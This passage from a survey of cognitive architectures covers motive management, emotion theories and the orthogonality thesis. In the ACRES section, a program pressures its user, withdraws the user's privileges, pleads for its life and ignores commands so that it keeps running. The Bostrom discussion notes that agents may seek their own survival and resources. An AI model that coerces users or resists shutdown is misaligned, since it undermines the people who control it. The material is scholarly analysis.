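*D* = *p* + *nDt*, which gives *D* = *p* / (1 − *nt*).

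For example, suppose that the longest step takes one second and that finding plans for an event takes 0.05 seconds. With 10 events per second, PRS notices every event within 2 seconds. With 18 events per second, the maximum delay rises to 10 seconds. With 20, events arrive as fast as PRS can process them, and the delay has no upper limit. An attention filter could help, but only if it examined each event in much less than 0.05 seconds.

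A system can notice an event in time and still respond too late. PRS might detect within two seconds that a baby was near a ditch and then spend a minute choosing a nanny. Ingrand and Georgeff suggest that designers either require every decision procedure to finish within a fixed time or add a metalevel plan that stops other work and starts a response to the emergency.

Ingrand and Georgeff applied PRS to the space shuttle's reaction control system, the thrusters that control which way the shuttle points. At least four mission controllers normally watched this system throughout a flight. Ingrand and Georgeff ran two linked copies of PRS on three faults: a failed pressure sensor, a failed regulator and a leaking manifold. The tests took about six minutes, and PRS could have handled them at three times normal speed. It typically detected events within a few sixtieths of a second, and always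 in under a second. Mission controllers who evaluated PRS found that it carried out its procedures much faster than a person could.

These results show that a program can control its own reasoning and still react quickly. They provide less evidence about how to assess motives, because the designers had already written metalevel plans that put the most urgent procedures first. Ingrand and Georgeff had also not yet compared different metalevel strategies, so the tests do not show how much this set of plans contributed.

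### Goals in later agent designs

PRS became a model for *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. In these designs, a desire is something the agent would like to bring about, and an intention is something it has committed to doing. Commitment saves the agent from comparing all its desires again at every step, but it also requires rules for changing intentions.

Later researchers defined these rules more precisely than the nursemaid's specification had. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) covers achievement goals, such as bringing Bi to the recharge point, and maintenance goals, such as keeping its battery above a certain level. Maintenance goals are like Covrigaru and Lindsay's homeostatic goals.

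*Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* defines what happens when an agent drops, aborts, suspends or resumes a goal, including the effects on its plans and subgoals. These details matter in the nursery, where a nanny carrying a baby still has to put it down somewhere safe if the nursemaid gives up on moving it.

Such definitions specify how an agent can drop a goal, but the agent still needs a reason to drop one goal and keep another. Leask's *GROVE* gives a BDI agent preferences among the possible ways its plans could unfold, which the agent uses to decide how to revise conflicting intentions. These preferences serve the same purpose as importance, urgency, cost and opportunity in Beaudoin and Sloman's work, but someone still has to supply them. Research on agents that choose their own objectives also continues under the name "goal reasoning",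 which Aha (2018) describes in *Goal Reasoning* as a useful ability for some autonomous systems.

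## Emotions as side effects or as built-in signals

Beaudoin's list of management faults includes disruption by insistent goals, which looks much like worry, although no part of the nursemaid is designed to produce worry. Sloman, Beaudoin and their colleagues think many human emotions are similar side effects of mechanisms that serve other purposes. Other researchers accept much of the same design but think emotions have their own function, so designers should build them in as signals or as a separate component.

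### Three layers and three kinds of emotion

In Sloman's later work, an emotion is a state in which a mechanism that monitors other processes tends to interrupt, redirect or modulate them. Modulating a process means changing how it runs without stopping it, for example by making someone's thinking hastier or more careful. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001), Sloman divides these states into three kinds, which arise from the reactive, deliberative and meta-management layers of his architecture.

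| Kind of emotion | Layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Reactive, which responds at once without comparing options | A loud bang startles someone |
| Secondary | Deliberative, which imagines and compares possible actions | Someone is apprehensive about a risky plan |
| Tertiary | Meta-management, which monitors and controls deliberation | A student tries to work but keeps thinking about someone |

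Primary emotions depend on an *alarm* mechanism. As Sloman describes it, an alarm takes inputs from many parts of the architecture, reacts to simple patterns, and can reorganise the whole system very quickly. When a pedestrian hears a horn, the alarm makes them stop walking and talking before the deliberative layer has worked out what is coming. In *Mental Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020) add that a thought can also trigger an alarm, as when someone suddenly realises that a plan may have a disastrous side effect.

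On this view, the emotions a creature can have depend on the layers it has. A newborn may look upset when people laugh at its expression, but Sloman doubts that it can feel humiliated, because it may lack the architecture that humiliation requires. He also uses the layers to explain why theorists disagree so much about emotion. He compares the theorists to the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. Someone who studies only startled people, for instance, could easily conclude that every emotion is brief and bodily.

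The classification is only as good as the architecture it is based on, which Sloman admits is hard to check. Infinitely many designs could produce the same behaviour, so nobody can work out an animal's architecture from its behaviour alone. He proposes narrowing the choice to designs that could have evolved, could run on a brain and could account for a wide range of human abilities.

### Grief as a loss of control

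Beaudoin, in *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*, writes that he coined the word "perturbance" in 1992 because there was so much confusion about the word "emotion". Sloman later replaced it with "tertiary emotion", a change Beaudoin strongly disagrees with. Emotion researchers now tend to define emotions as short episodes, but grief can last for months. Calling it an emotion therefore starts an argument about the word before anyone has explained grief itself.

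Wright and colleagues used grief as their main example in 1996, and described perturbance as a partial or total loss of control of attention. Beaudoin, in *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, gives a later version of the analysis, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Over years together, one person's mind builds an *attachment structure* around another person. It includes motive generators, expectations, plans and preferences that concern the other person.
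2. The other person dies. The survivor's belief changes at once, but the attachment structure stays in place and goes on producing motives, such as a wish to talk to the dead person or to have acted differently.
3. These motives still receive high insistence, so they pass the filter and take attention away from whatever the survivor is doing.
4. The survivor decides to think about something else. But people have little deliberate control over how insistent their motives are, so the motives return.
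5. The mind slowly reorganises the habits, plans and expectations that it had built around the other person.

Suppose a man always told his wife about his day when he got home. After her death, a funny remark at work may still trigger the wish to tell her. He knows she is dead, but the motive generator that responds to the remark does not check whether she is alive. Beaudoin compares adjusting to such a loss to moving to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. Drivers learn the new rule in a moment, but they also have to change what they expect, where they look and how they react.

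The reorganisation is slow partly because it needs the same limited attention that grief already takes up. Beaudoin and colleagues add that mourners have to think at length about the dead person to detach themselves, and that this thinking can keep the perturbance going.

The analysis explains the loss of control in grief better than it explains the pain. Beaudoin and colleagues apply the same concept to limerence, the psychologist Dorothy Tennov's word for the obsessive early stage of romantic love. Someone in love is building an attachment structure, while a mourner is dismantling one, but both keep thinking about one person. Since the lover may be delighted about this, loss of control can't be what makes grief painful. Wright and colleagues described the states that occur in grief as "negatively valenced", meaning they involve a negative evaluation, and some other part of the design has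 to supply that evaluation.

In *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, one of several commentaries printed with the 1996 paper, Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) objected that the paper reduced the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglected its other possible functions. Beaudoin's later version partly answers this objection. He suggests that the mind may go on seeking a lost person because separation was often temporary in the evolutionary past. The pain may also teach people what an attachment was worth, he suggests, and lasting grief may show others how deep the mourner's commitments are. If he is right, grief may be more than a side effect, at least in people, because natural selection could have favoured minds in which this particular loss of control was long and painful.

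Dan Lloyd gave a smaller example in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*. While he was puzzling over what to write, his one-year-old daughter was opening and closing a cabinet door. He imagined losing someone he loved, felt a pang of love for his daughter, and stopped thinking about the paper. Lloyd calls such feelings perturbances, but such an interruption is a perturbance only if he would have found it hard to put the feeling aside. If he could have gone straight back to work, the filter had merely let in one insistent motive.

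Boden's commentary praised the paper for its message that emotions are essential to any complex intelligent system because they control and schedule its activities. Sloman rejected that reading. In his design, the filter and the management processes do the controlling and scheduling, and perturbance occurs when they fail to keep a motive out. Boden also expected critics to complain that the paper left out consciousness. She replied that the bereaved people it quoted often described their grief by its effects on their thoughts and actions, and not as a pure sensation. In their *Response to the Commentaries* (1996), Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin accepted that their architecture still had to accommodate some of the phenomena the commentators had raised.

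A year later, part of the design was running as a program. Wright and Sloman (1997), in *MINDER1*, described an agent with limited resources in a simulated, changing world, and showed that perturbance could emerge from the interactions of its parts. They called the architecture "protoemotional", which is fair. MINDER1 supports the claim that a system for handling motives can lose control of its attention without a component designed to cause this. It had no attachment structure built up over years, so it provides little evidence about whether human grief works as the theory describes.

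### Worry, earworms and sleepless nights

Psychologists use the term "repetitive thought" for a large group of states, including worry, rumination and intrusive memories. The psychologist Edward Watkins defended the term in 2008, partly because it does not commit anyone to a theory. Beaudoin and colleagues consider this a weakness. If a thought intrudes, something must have produced it, something must have let it in, and something must have been busy with another task. The term leaves out these mechanisms, and it also groups together states that differ in important ways. Watkins's list includes planning and problem-solving as well as depressive rumination.

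Perturbance separates these cases by what would happen if the person tried to stop. Someone who spends every evening happily planning a holiday has repetitive thoughts, but they are not in a state of perturbance if they could easily turn to their tax return. Someone happily infatuated may be in one even if they have never tried to think about anything else, because they would fail if they tried. This makes perturbance harder to measure than repetitive thought. A questionnaire about how often a thought occurs would not be enough, and researchers would have to ask people to put the thought aside and see whether it came back.

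Beaudoin and colleagues repeat Sloman and Croucher's 1981 comparison of emotion to *thrashing* in a computer. A computer running too many programs for its memory may spend most of its time moving data in and out of memory and make little progress on any program. Thrashing happens because useful mechanisms are overloaded, not because engineers design it. Perturbance is "afunctional" in the same way, since the loss of control has no function even though the filter and the motive generators do.

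This theory differs from Simon's in what it counts as a disturbance. Simon linked emotion to interrupts of a largely serial processor. In the later theory, a motive can also use up some resources while the main task continues, or make thinking slower, faster, more careful or more abstract. For example, a woman waiting for medical test results may work all afternoon without interruption, but her concern about them may still cause her to make twice her usual number of mistakes.

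The most extreme case is an earworm, a tune that someone can't get out of their head. Beaudoin and colleagues say that a motivator could be insistent even if it had no importance, no urgency and no power to produce action. They take this as a sign that no sharp line separates emotion from the rest of cognition. The example also makes perturbance a poor definition of emotion, since few people would say that a jingle had put them in an emotional state. The term works better as a name for one feature that grief, worry, addiction and earworms share.

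Beaudoin has also used the concept to explain insomnia. At bedtime little competes with an insistent motive, and tiredness makes the motive harder to postpone. His theory adds that the brain treats insistent motives as a signal to delay sleep, and loose, varied imagery as a signal that sleep can begin. From this he derived a technique called serial diverse imagining, in which people who can't sleep picture one unrelated scene after another. The images should keep worries out and resemble the thoughts of someone falling asleep. In 2020 Beaudoin and colleagues were still waiting for thorough experiments. Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because any absorbing task might keep worries out. To test the claim about imagery, researchers could compare unrelated scenes with an equally absorbing story.

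### Signals at turning points in a plan

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (1987), Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird start, like Sloman, with an agent that has many goals and limited time in an uncertain world. But they think emotions coordinate the parts of the mind and "are not just inco-ordinations or side effects".

In their theory, the mind consists of many processors that work fairly independently, each with its own goal. The processors exchange two kinds of signal. A propositional signal has content, such as "the taxi is late", which a processor has to interpret. An *emotion signal* has no content and spreads through the whole system, much like a hormone, activating some processors and switching others off. The system then stays in a particular mode until the matter is settled or abandoned.

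Oatley and Johnson-Laird propose at least five modes. Each begins at a *juncture*, usually a point where a plan's chances of success change.

| Emotion | Juncture | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | It is achieving its subgoals | Continues the plan, with changes if necessary |
| Sadness | A major plan fails or an active goal is lost | Does nothing, or looks for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens its self-preservation | Stops, watches carefully or escapes |
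| Anger | Something frustrates the current plan | Tries harder or attacks |
| Disgust | Something violates a goal concerning taste | Rejects the substance or withdraws |

For example, someone alone in a house watching television hears a door open. The emotion signal stops them watching and puts the whole system into a mode that prepares it for danger, perhaps before they work out who might be at the door. If they find nobody there, they may remain alert for some time. The mode explains why they do not simply go back to the programme, which an interrupt alone would not explain.

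A signal without content is fast because the mind doesn't have to interpret it or reason about what to do. But it can leave people unsure what their emotion is about. Oatley and Johnson-Laird mention speakers who lean forward and talk loudly, and discover that they are angry only when someone asks them why. People have to interpret the emotion consciously, and they can get it wrong.

A mode also leaves more choice than a reflex. In insects, a cue often triggers one fixed action, whereas fear narrows a mammal's options to a few, such as freezing, fleeing or fighting. Complex emotions such as jealousy and remorse combine a basic mode with an interpretation, often of other people's actions and promises. In this scheme, embarrassment is a form of anxiety that requires an adult's idea of how they appear to others.

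A difficulty produces an unpleasant mode when the system can't deal with it locally. An experienced programmer who finds a bug usually knows what kind of repair it needs, so the plan continues and the programmer stays happy. A beginner facing a computer that is waiting for input doesn't know what to type, whether the next key will make things worse, or whether other people will think they are stupid. The small problem threatens several goals at once, so the beginner becomes anxious or angry.

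The list of five modes rests mainly on evidence that people in different cultures recognise the same facial expressions. This is a doubtful way to count the modes of an internal control system, since a mode could exist without a distinct facial expression. Oatley and Johnson-Laird expected the number to change with new evidence. Happiness also fits the theory less well than the other four modes, because it leaves the current plan in place and so has no transition to organise. Oatley and Johnson-Laird had not yet simulated their system, and said they could not fully specify how it worked until someone did.

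Their account of sadness and the perturbance account of grief explain different parts of bereavement. A mode that makes a person do nothing, or look for a new plan, could explain why mourners withdraw from ordinary life, but not why a man wants to tell his dead wife a joke. Explaining that requires a mechanism that keeps producing motives belonging to the old plan.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird also describe how a side effect can become a signal. Chemical processes in cells tend to oscillate because of delays, and body clocks evolved from these oscillations. When people sneer, they partly uncover a canine tooth, as an animal does before it bites. The movement no longer prepares a person to bite, but it serves as a signal to keep away. Emotions may likewise have begun as by-products of interrupts and later acquired a function, although a robot that was built rather than evolved would have only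 the by-product.

### Two programs with emotions

By 1987, at least two programs had been designed to produce emotions. Rolf Pfeifer's *A computer simulation approach to the study of emotional behavior* (1982) presented one of them, FEELER. Pfeifer wrote the program at Carnegie Mellon University, where he consulted Simon, among others. FEELER applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this" to a working memory. It has a separate memory for the body's arousal, because arousal fades at a different rate from thoughts.

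In Pfeifer's main example, the model is carrying out a plan to travel by plane when the taxi to the airport gets a flat tyre. The interruption raises arousal by an amount that depends on its surprise multiplied by its importance. With invented numbers, a flat tyre with a surprise of 0.8 gives 0.72 on the way to a flight, where the importance is 0.9, but only 0.08 on an aimless drive, where the importance is 0.1.

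Arousal determines how strong the emotion is, and a set of rules determines which emotion it is. If the situation is bad for the model, and somebody caused it and was in control, the model generates anger at that person. For example, the anger would be directed at the driver if he or she had ignored a worn tyre. Simon's theory had no step for determining which emotion occurs, so it could not explain why one interruption makes people angry and another makes them afraid.

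The anger then affects other processes. One rule produces the goal of harming the person responsible, which may mean only shouting at them. Two others produce the goals of reconsidering the anger and of counting to ten, which gives the anger time to fade. If someone else comes into view, a further rule can generate anger at them too, although they had nothing to do with the tyre. The model does not have to pursue any of these goals. A higher-level mechanism chooses between them, but Pfeifer had done little work on it, so there was no good account of how FEELER would choose between shouting at the driver and calming down.

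The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda held that emotions serve an agent's *concerns*, which are deep and lasting needs. In 1987, he and Jaap Swagerman described ACRES (Artificial Concern Realization System), a program that answered queries about a database and had its own concerns. In decreasing order of importance, these included continuing to run, receiving fast, accurate and varied input, answering queries, and switching a debugging display on and off.

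ACRES printed ordinary answers in normal type and emotional messages in capitals. The emotional messages were meant to make the user type faster, make fewer mistakes or send more interesting commands. If the user did not improve, ACRES gradually withdrew privileges, first the ability to change the database and later the ability to read it.

In one session, the user tried to bore ACRES by repeatedly entering the command to switch off debugging. When asked for its last emotion, ACRES reported self-hatred at 89 per cent, anger at 88 per cent and disgust at 79 per cent. The user then entered the command to end the program, which took effect only if entered twice, and ACRES printed a plea for its life. When the user sent another debugging command instead of sparing it, ACRES ignored the command and repeated the plea, because staying alive had higher priority than answering.

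In *Analysis of a model of emotions*, David Moffat, Frijda and Hans Phaf tested ACRES against 13 requirements. It met most of them. For example, it had several concerns of different importance and some real power over its surroundings. But it did not treat some situations as more urgent than others, and its emotions did not vary in intensity, despite the percentages. The faults they found are more useful than the overall score, because Moffat drew up the requirements after the program existed and the evidence that its behaviour seemed plausible was informal.

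One fault of ACRES was that it could praise and scold a user at the same time. It would tell someone who quickly typed the same command over and over that they were pleasantly fast and also that they were boring. People usually avoid this because they can predict the effect of what they say. For example, an employee who is furious with the boss may say nothing to avoid losing the job. ACRES had a planner, but it worked in isolation, so one concern could not count against a plan that another had started. Moffat and colleagues proposed that every concern should be able to inspect a plan while the planner is still building it.

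ACRES could also switch instantly from anger to happiness because it had almost no memory. Human moods change more slowly, partly because body chemistry changes slowly. Moffat and colleagues thought that remembering recent goals would similarly steady an agent's emotions, since the agent would stay angry until it saw that the cause had gone.

The most revealing fault of ACRES was that it distinguished emotion from other motivation by an arbitrary level of importance set in its source code. Concerns above that level produced emotional messages and concerns below it produced ordinary ones, but the program processed both in the same way. ACRES shows that an agent can protect its concerns by putting pressure on people, but not that it needs emotions to do so, because a program with the plain goal of getting faster input could make the same complaints and impose the same penalties.

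Moffat and colleagues proposed a better distinction between motives and emotions. A hungry animal that finds food in its usual way has a motive but no emotion. If its usual way fails, or seems likely to fail, the problem demands much more effort, and the animal becomes frustrated and may then despair. If food appears at that point, it feels relief, although it is no hungrier than before. In their account, emotion arises when demands on limited resources become heavy, as Sloman would expect, but its purpose is to arouse the whole system to deal with the problem, as Oatley and Johnson-Laird held.

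In a 2001 paper, Sloman criticises programs that contain a variable with a name like "angry" and a script for what to do when its value is high. He calls such models shallow because they connect inputs to outputs in a fairly simple way. He accepts them as entertainment or teaching aids, and wrote one himself in which simulated robots could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, but he objects that the variable's name explains nothing. FEELER and ACRES are less shallow than his examples, since their emotions change which goals they pursue. But in both programs the emotions are there because a programmer wrote rules for them, so neither can show that a system without such rules would need them.

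### The case for an emotion component

Three IBM researchers, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), made the fullest case against Sloman's view in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*. They admired much of his architecture but thought it might be unworkable without an emotion mechanism. They gave this mechanism four tasks: coordinating the layers, responding flexibly to new situations, learning from experience what things mean, and acquiring and acting on new goals.

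Alvarado and colleagues point out that psychologists can change someone's mood and measure the effect on memory, perception and attention. Good moods help with learning and solving problems, which is hard to explain if emotion consists only of alarms and conflicts over resources. The researchers also dispute Sloman's claim that tertiary emotions need not involve the body, since guilt, for instance, produces measurable signs of stress. They think that emotion influences almost all human thought, mostly without people noticing, and that strong feelings such as rage are only its most visible part.

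Their other main argument is that without a general emotion mechanism, the designer has to anticipate every conflict between processes and write a response to each. A system with 20 processes, for example, has 190 pairs that might conflict. A common signal would let each process report that things are going well or badly, and the rest of the system could respond without needing the details.

Alvarado and colleagues suggest building the signal from two quantities. *Valence* measures how good or bad something is for the agent's goals, and *arousal* measures how strongly the agent should react. For example, a delivery robot's wheel might start to slip on an unfamiliar kind of floor. The robot has no rule for this floor, but it is falling behind schedule, so valence drops and arousal rises. High arousal narrows its attention to the wheels and makes it store a strong memory of the floor. The next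 time the robot sees that kind of floor, valence drops before it gets there, and it goes around.

Alvarado and colleagues proposed four levels of emotional control, which regulate the body, responses to the environment, attention, and conscious thought about oneself. Each level also needs a way to reduce emotion, since an agent that stayed highly aroused would wear itself out. They planned to put these ideas into Joshua Blue, a system that would learn from experience in a rich social environment, as a child does. Joshua Blue stores concepts in a network, and activation called "interest" spreads from one concept to another. They expected language and common sense to develop from this, guided by emotion. Joshua Blue had not shown these abilities by the time of the 2002 paper, so it was not yet evidence that the emotional component helps.

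Sloman could reply to Alvarado and colleagues with his distinction between having emotions and needing them. He could also repeat his complaint about stretching the word "emotion", which they use for almost every preference and evaluation. They argue that scientists should not define emotion in advance, because definitions improve as research proceeds. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but in this dispute the lack of a definition hides how much the two sides agree. Sloman's architecture already has alarms that affect every layer, and he could also accept a valence signal without calling it an emotion.

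Alvarado and colleagues also overstate what Sloman denies when they attribute to him the view that emotion, as a by-product, has no direct causal role in thought or behaviour. By-products can have large effects. Thrashing, for example, can bring a computer almost to a halt. Beaudoin and colleagues say that perturbance matters a great deal to an agent precisely because it affects the processes that control the agent. They deny only that any mechanism has the function of producing perturbance.

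The two views still differ on how to design the evaluations. The perturbance theory needs something like valence to explain why grief hurts and infatuation often doesn't, and its central mechanisms, insistence and the filter, do not provide it. A single global signal would fill this gap and save the designer work, but it would lose information, since the robot could not identify from a drop in valence alone whether the floor, the wheel or the load was the cause. Beaudoin and Sloman preferred to assess each goal separately on several dimensions, which keeps the information but takes longer.

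Evidence from human psychology can't settle which design is better for a robot, because evolution may have given people a workable solution rather than the best one. A designer could learn more by building two agents with the same computing power, giving only one a global signal of valence and arousal, and comparing how well they cope with dangers new to both. To test whether emotions can arise as side effects, the designer could remove the signal and overload the agent with urgent motives. MINDER1 suggests that the agent could still lose control of its attention.

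## Designable motives and the claim that intelligence and goals are independent

David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions. Philosophers still disagree about what he meant. Sloman's 2009 article on architecture-based motivation proposed a reading that he considered obviously true. On this reading, an animal or machine may have any number of facts and be very good at reasoning, planning and predicting, but it will do nothing unless it also has a mechanism that selects among its possible actions. For example, a car's navigation program may have a perfect map and be able to find the shortest route between any two addresses, but it gives no directions until someone enters a destination.

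McCarthy had made the same point in 1989 about programs that reason in logic. His program performs action x when the sentence *decide_to_do(x)* appears among its beliefs. He observed that if the program's axioms never mention *decide_to_do*, its conclusions will not mention it either. Axioms that are not about deciding would stay true even if the program had decided to do nothing, so they cannot imply that it has decided to eat. Adding a million facts about food would not help unless at least one of them linked facts to decisions.

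McCarthy also thought that some of the philosophical debate about beliefs and desires did not matter, because people can classify certain items as beliefs or not, as is convenient. In his program, even a decision is a belief. Hume's remark is therefore best read here as a claim about mechanisms, that some part of the system has to turn some of its contents into action, whatever people call those contents.

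### Exchanging the motive generator

If the mechanism that supplies motives is a separate part of an agent, a designer can replace it without changing anything else. For example, three robots in identical greenhouses could have the same cameras, planner and beliefs, and differ only in their motive generators. Each robot believes that the tomatoes' soil is dry, the peppers' soil is moist, a pot of basil is out of line, water moistens soil, and a heater dries it.

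| What the generator responds to | Motive | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | The tomatoes' soil should be moist | Fills a can and waters the tomatoes |
| Moist soil | The peppers' soil should be dry | Moves a heater next to the peppers |
| A pot out of line | The basil should stand in the row | Lifts the basil and puts it in the row |

Replacing the generator changes the top-level motive and all the goals derived from it. For example, only the robot that waters tomatoes has a reason to fill the can. The beliefs and the planner stay the same, so any of the robots could work out how to water the tomatoes if someone asked. In symbols, the generator turns beliefs *B* into a motive *G(B)*, and the planner turns beliefs and a motive *m* into a plan *P(B, m)*. The robot therefore carries out *P(B, G(B))*, and replacing *G* changes the motive given to *P* without changing *P* itself.

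An examiner who set all three robots the same tasks would therefore give them the same marks. The robot with the heater dries soil as competently as the neighbouring robot waters it, but someone who only watched them might call the robot with the heater stupid, assuming that any sensible gardener wants healthy peppers.

The robots do not stay identical for long. After a month, one knows how much water a tomato plant needs, and another knows which pots are heavy. Simon held that motives determine what an agent attends to and therefore what it learns. Robots with different generators will gradually form different beliefs, and perhaps develop different skills if the planner improves with practice.

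Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used a sponge to show how beliefs and desires jointly determine behaviour. A mind that wants a wet sponge, and knows what water does, will put the sponge in water. If it believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire. There are four combinations in all:

| | Believes that water wets and fire burns | Believes that fire wets and water burns |
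|---|---|---|
| Wants a wet sponge | Puts it in water | Sets it on fire |
| Wants a burnt sponge | Sets it on fire | Puts it in water |

Someone who sees a mind burn a sponge cannot tell whether it wants the sponge burnt or wants it wet and wrongly believes that fire will wet it. Experience can reveal the difference, because a mind that wants a wet sponge may learn that fire doesn't work and switch to water, while one that wants a burnt sponge has already succeeded. Learning can correct how a mind pursues its goal, but nothing in the example gives either mind a reason to change the goal itself.

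### The orthogonality thesis

The greenhouse robots have one level of ability and three motives. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a much broader claim, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, like a top-level motive. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, with each point representing a possible agent. One such agent is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like this than one with human-like values.

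By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, for instance by booking all his painful dental appointments for Tuesdays.

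Bostrom attaches some conditions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent may also need enough processing power for a goal to influence its decisions, or it would not really have that goal. A sentence about straight rows stored in the greenhouse robot would not be one of the robot's motives if no part of the robot ever read it. Sloman would have agreed, since he defined motives by what they do. Some goals may also be unstable in an agent that can modify itself, because an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

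The thesis concerns what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even people who know how to build a superintelligent agent, one far more intelligent than any human, may find it hard to give that agent a particular goal.

Since an agent's intelligence reveals little about its goals, Bostrom suggests looking at its design to predict its behaviour. If the designers can build in a lasting goal, anyone who knows that goal can predict that the agent will pursue it. A digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Even when nobody knows an agent's final goals, one can expect it to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as its own survival and more resources.

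The kind of agent Sloman described would be harder to predict from its design. Someone who knew its first motive generators would not know which others it would acquire from experience, just as parents cannot predict which football club their child will support.

### Armstrong's defence

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. In 2013 his Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong gave a longer defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*, which he begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to become much less efficient, for example, would not stay highly intelligent. Other goals are so complicated that they would cripple any agent, as when an agent needs twenty years to check what its goal is. Armstrong sets these goals aside and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more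 or less any other final goal. He does not claim that an agent's goals could vary freely while it was becoming more intelligent.

The argument is short for agents with unlimited computing power. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent, maximises whatever reward signal it receives, so one can give it any measurable goal by choosing the signal. No real machine could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent that designs a smaller one to pursue the same goal. He argues that the smaller agent could exist in our world even though its designer couldn't.

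This thought experiment assumes that an efficient design exists for every goal, which an opponent would deny. It works better as a challenge to opponents. Armstrong points out that they must believe there is some goal for which even a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years could not build an efficient agent.

Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true for one type of real program, which scores every possible outcome with a formula called a *utility function* and chooses the action with the highest expected score. A programmer could replace the formula, and the program would still analyse data, predict and plan in the same way. This is the greenhouse exchange with a formula in place of a motive generator. Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that a single scale could represent human motives, but the exchange works with any source of goals that is separate from the planner,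 whether or not it uses a single scale.

Many designs have no separate part of this kind, including Armstrong's examples of neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings, so he needs other arguments for them. One argument starts with the variety of human motives. He thinks that if a person with a certain goal has ever existed, people who could build a human-level AI could also build one with that goal.

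He then extends the range by turning means into ends. Someone held at gunpoint may work hard at almost any task, and the gun does not change how intelligent they are. An AI could contain both a "gunman" component, which would measure progress towards a goal, and a "worker" component, which would do the thinking and want only to survive. If progress stopped, the gunman would punish or erase the worker. The AI as a whole would then pursue any goal that the gunman could measure, although for the worker that goal would be only a means of survival.

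For AIs far more intelligent than people, Armstrong uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI of human ability whose only goal is for pots to stand in straight rows. This AI could ask the oracle what each of its options would cause, and choose the one that best achieves its goal. The combined system would be superintelligent and would still have only that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why nobody could connect one to an AI with an unsuitable goal.

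Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligent AIs would converge on the same few goals, perhaps because they would all discover the same morality. Convergence would have to happen even when builders who wanted a different goal expected it and tried to prevent it. He adds that the idea loses its appeal if one replaces "rational beings" with "superefficient algorithms", and repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

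The chess computer is a weak example because it has no information about hunger, and people who expect convergence are thinking of agents that understand moral questions. The oracle is a better example because it would need to understand a lot about hunger to predict what would happen if someone fed the hungry.

Armstrong concludes that his arguments make the thesis more likely for AIs that people could build, but do not prove it. For those AIs, he argues for a weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains final goals very little. In practice, he regards this mainly as a warning to designers that an intelligent AI will not have good goals unless they work carefully to provide them.

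### Three separate claims

Hume's remark, the greenhouse exchange and the orthogonality thesis correspond to three claims:

1. Beliefs alone do not move an agent.
2. One planner can serve many motives.
3. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

None of these claims implies the one after it, though it is easy to slide from each to the next. A spider may need some mechanism besides beliefs to make it start a web, yet have no general planner, because the skill it uses to build the web may be useless for anything else. A delivery robot's planner might serve thousands of motives about where parcels should be but fail to serve the motive that customers should feel welcome, because the robot has no information about feelings. Even if a planner could serve every motive at its present level of ability, that would not show that a far more capable planner could.

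Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation either. Even if understanding why suffering is bad always gave an agent some desire to prevent it, an agent with a stronger desire for straight rows of pots could still spend all its time arranging them. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire the relevant beliefs, or might work so differently from people that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

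The architectural researchers made the claim about beliefs explicitly in Sloman's reading of Hume, in McCarthy's note, and in Sloman's definition of motivators, which Beaudoin and Sloman quote. Under that definition, motivators select actions "in the light of beliefs", so beliefs inform the selection but do not make it.

The claim that planning methods are independent of goals is implicit in the planners' designs. The central administrator in Sloman's 1978 sketch searches the same catalogue of procedures for every purpose. The nursemaid uses the same methods to plan for low batteries and crowded rooms. The idea is older than both designs. The Logic Theory Program of 1956 could take different theorems as its goal without any change to its methods. Sloman went further by describing a machine that produces its own motives, which made the source of its goals part of the design.

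The claim about all levels of intelligence does not appear in Sloman and Croucher's abstract, Beaudoin and Sloman's proposal or Sloman's 1990 message. The message comes closest, where Sloman refers to a "huge space of possible designs for intelligent mechanisms". But even in a huge space, every design above a certain level of intelligence might share some goals. Sloman does not discuss that possibility there.

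The orthogonality thesis follows from a shared planner only with several further premises. One is that intelligence means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. The philosopher Vincent Müller also finds that the thesis requires an instrumental notion of intelligence. If intelligence included good judgement about what to want, the robot that dries out peppers would be less intelligent by definition.

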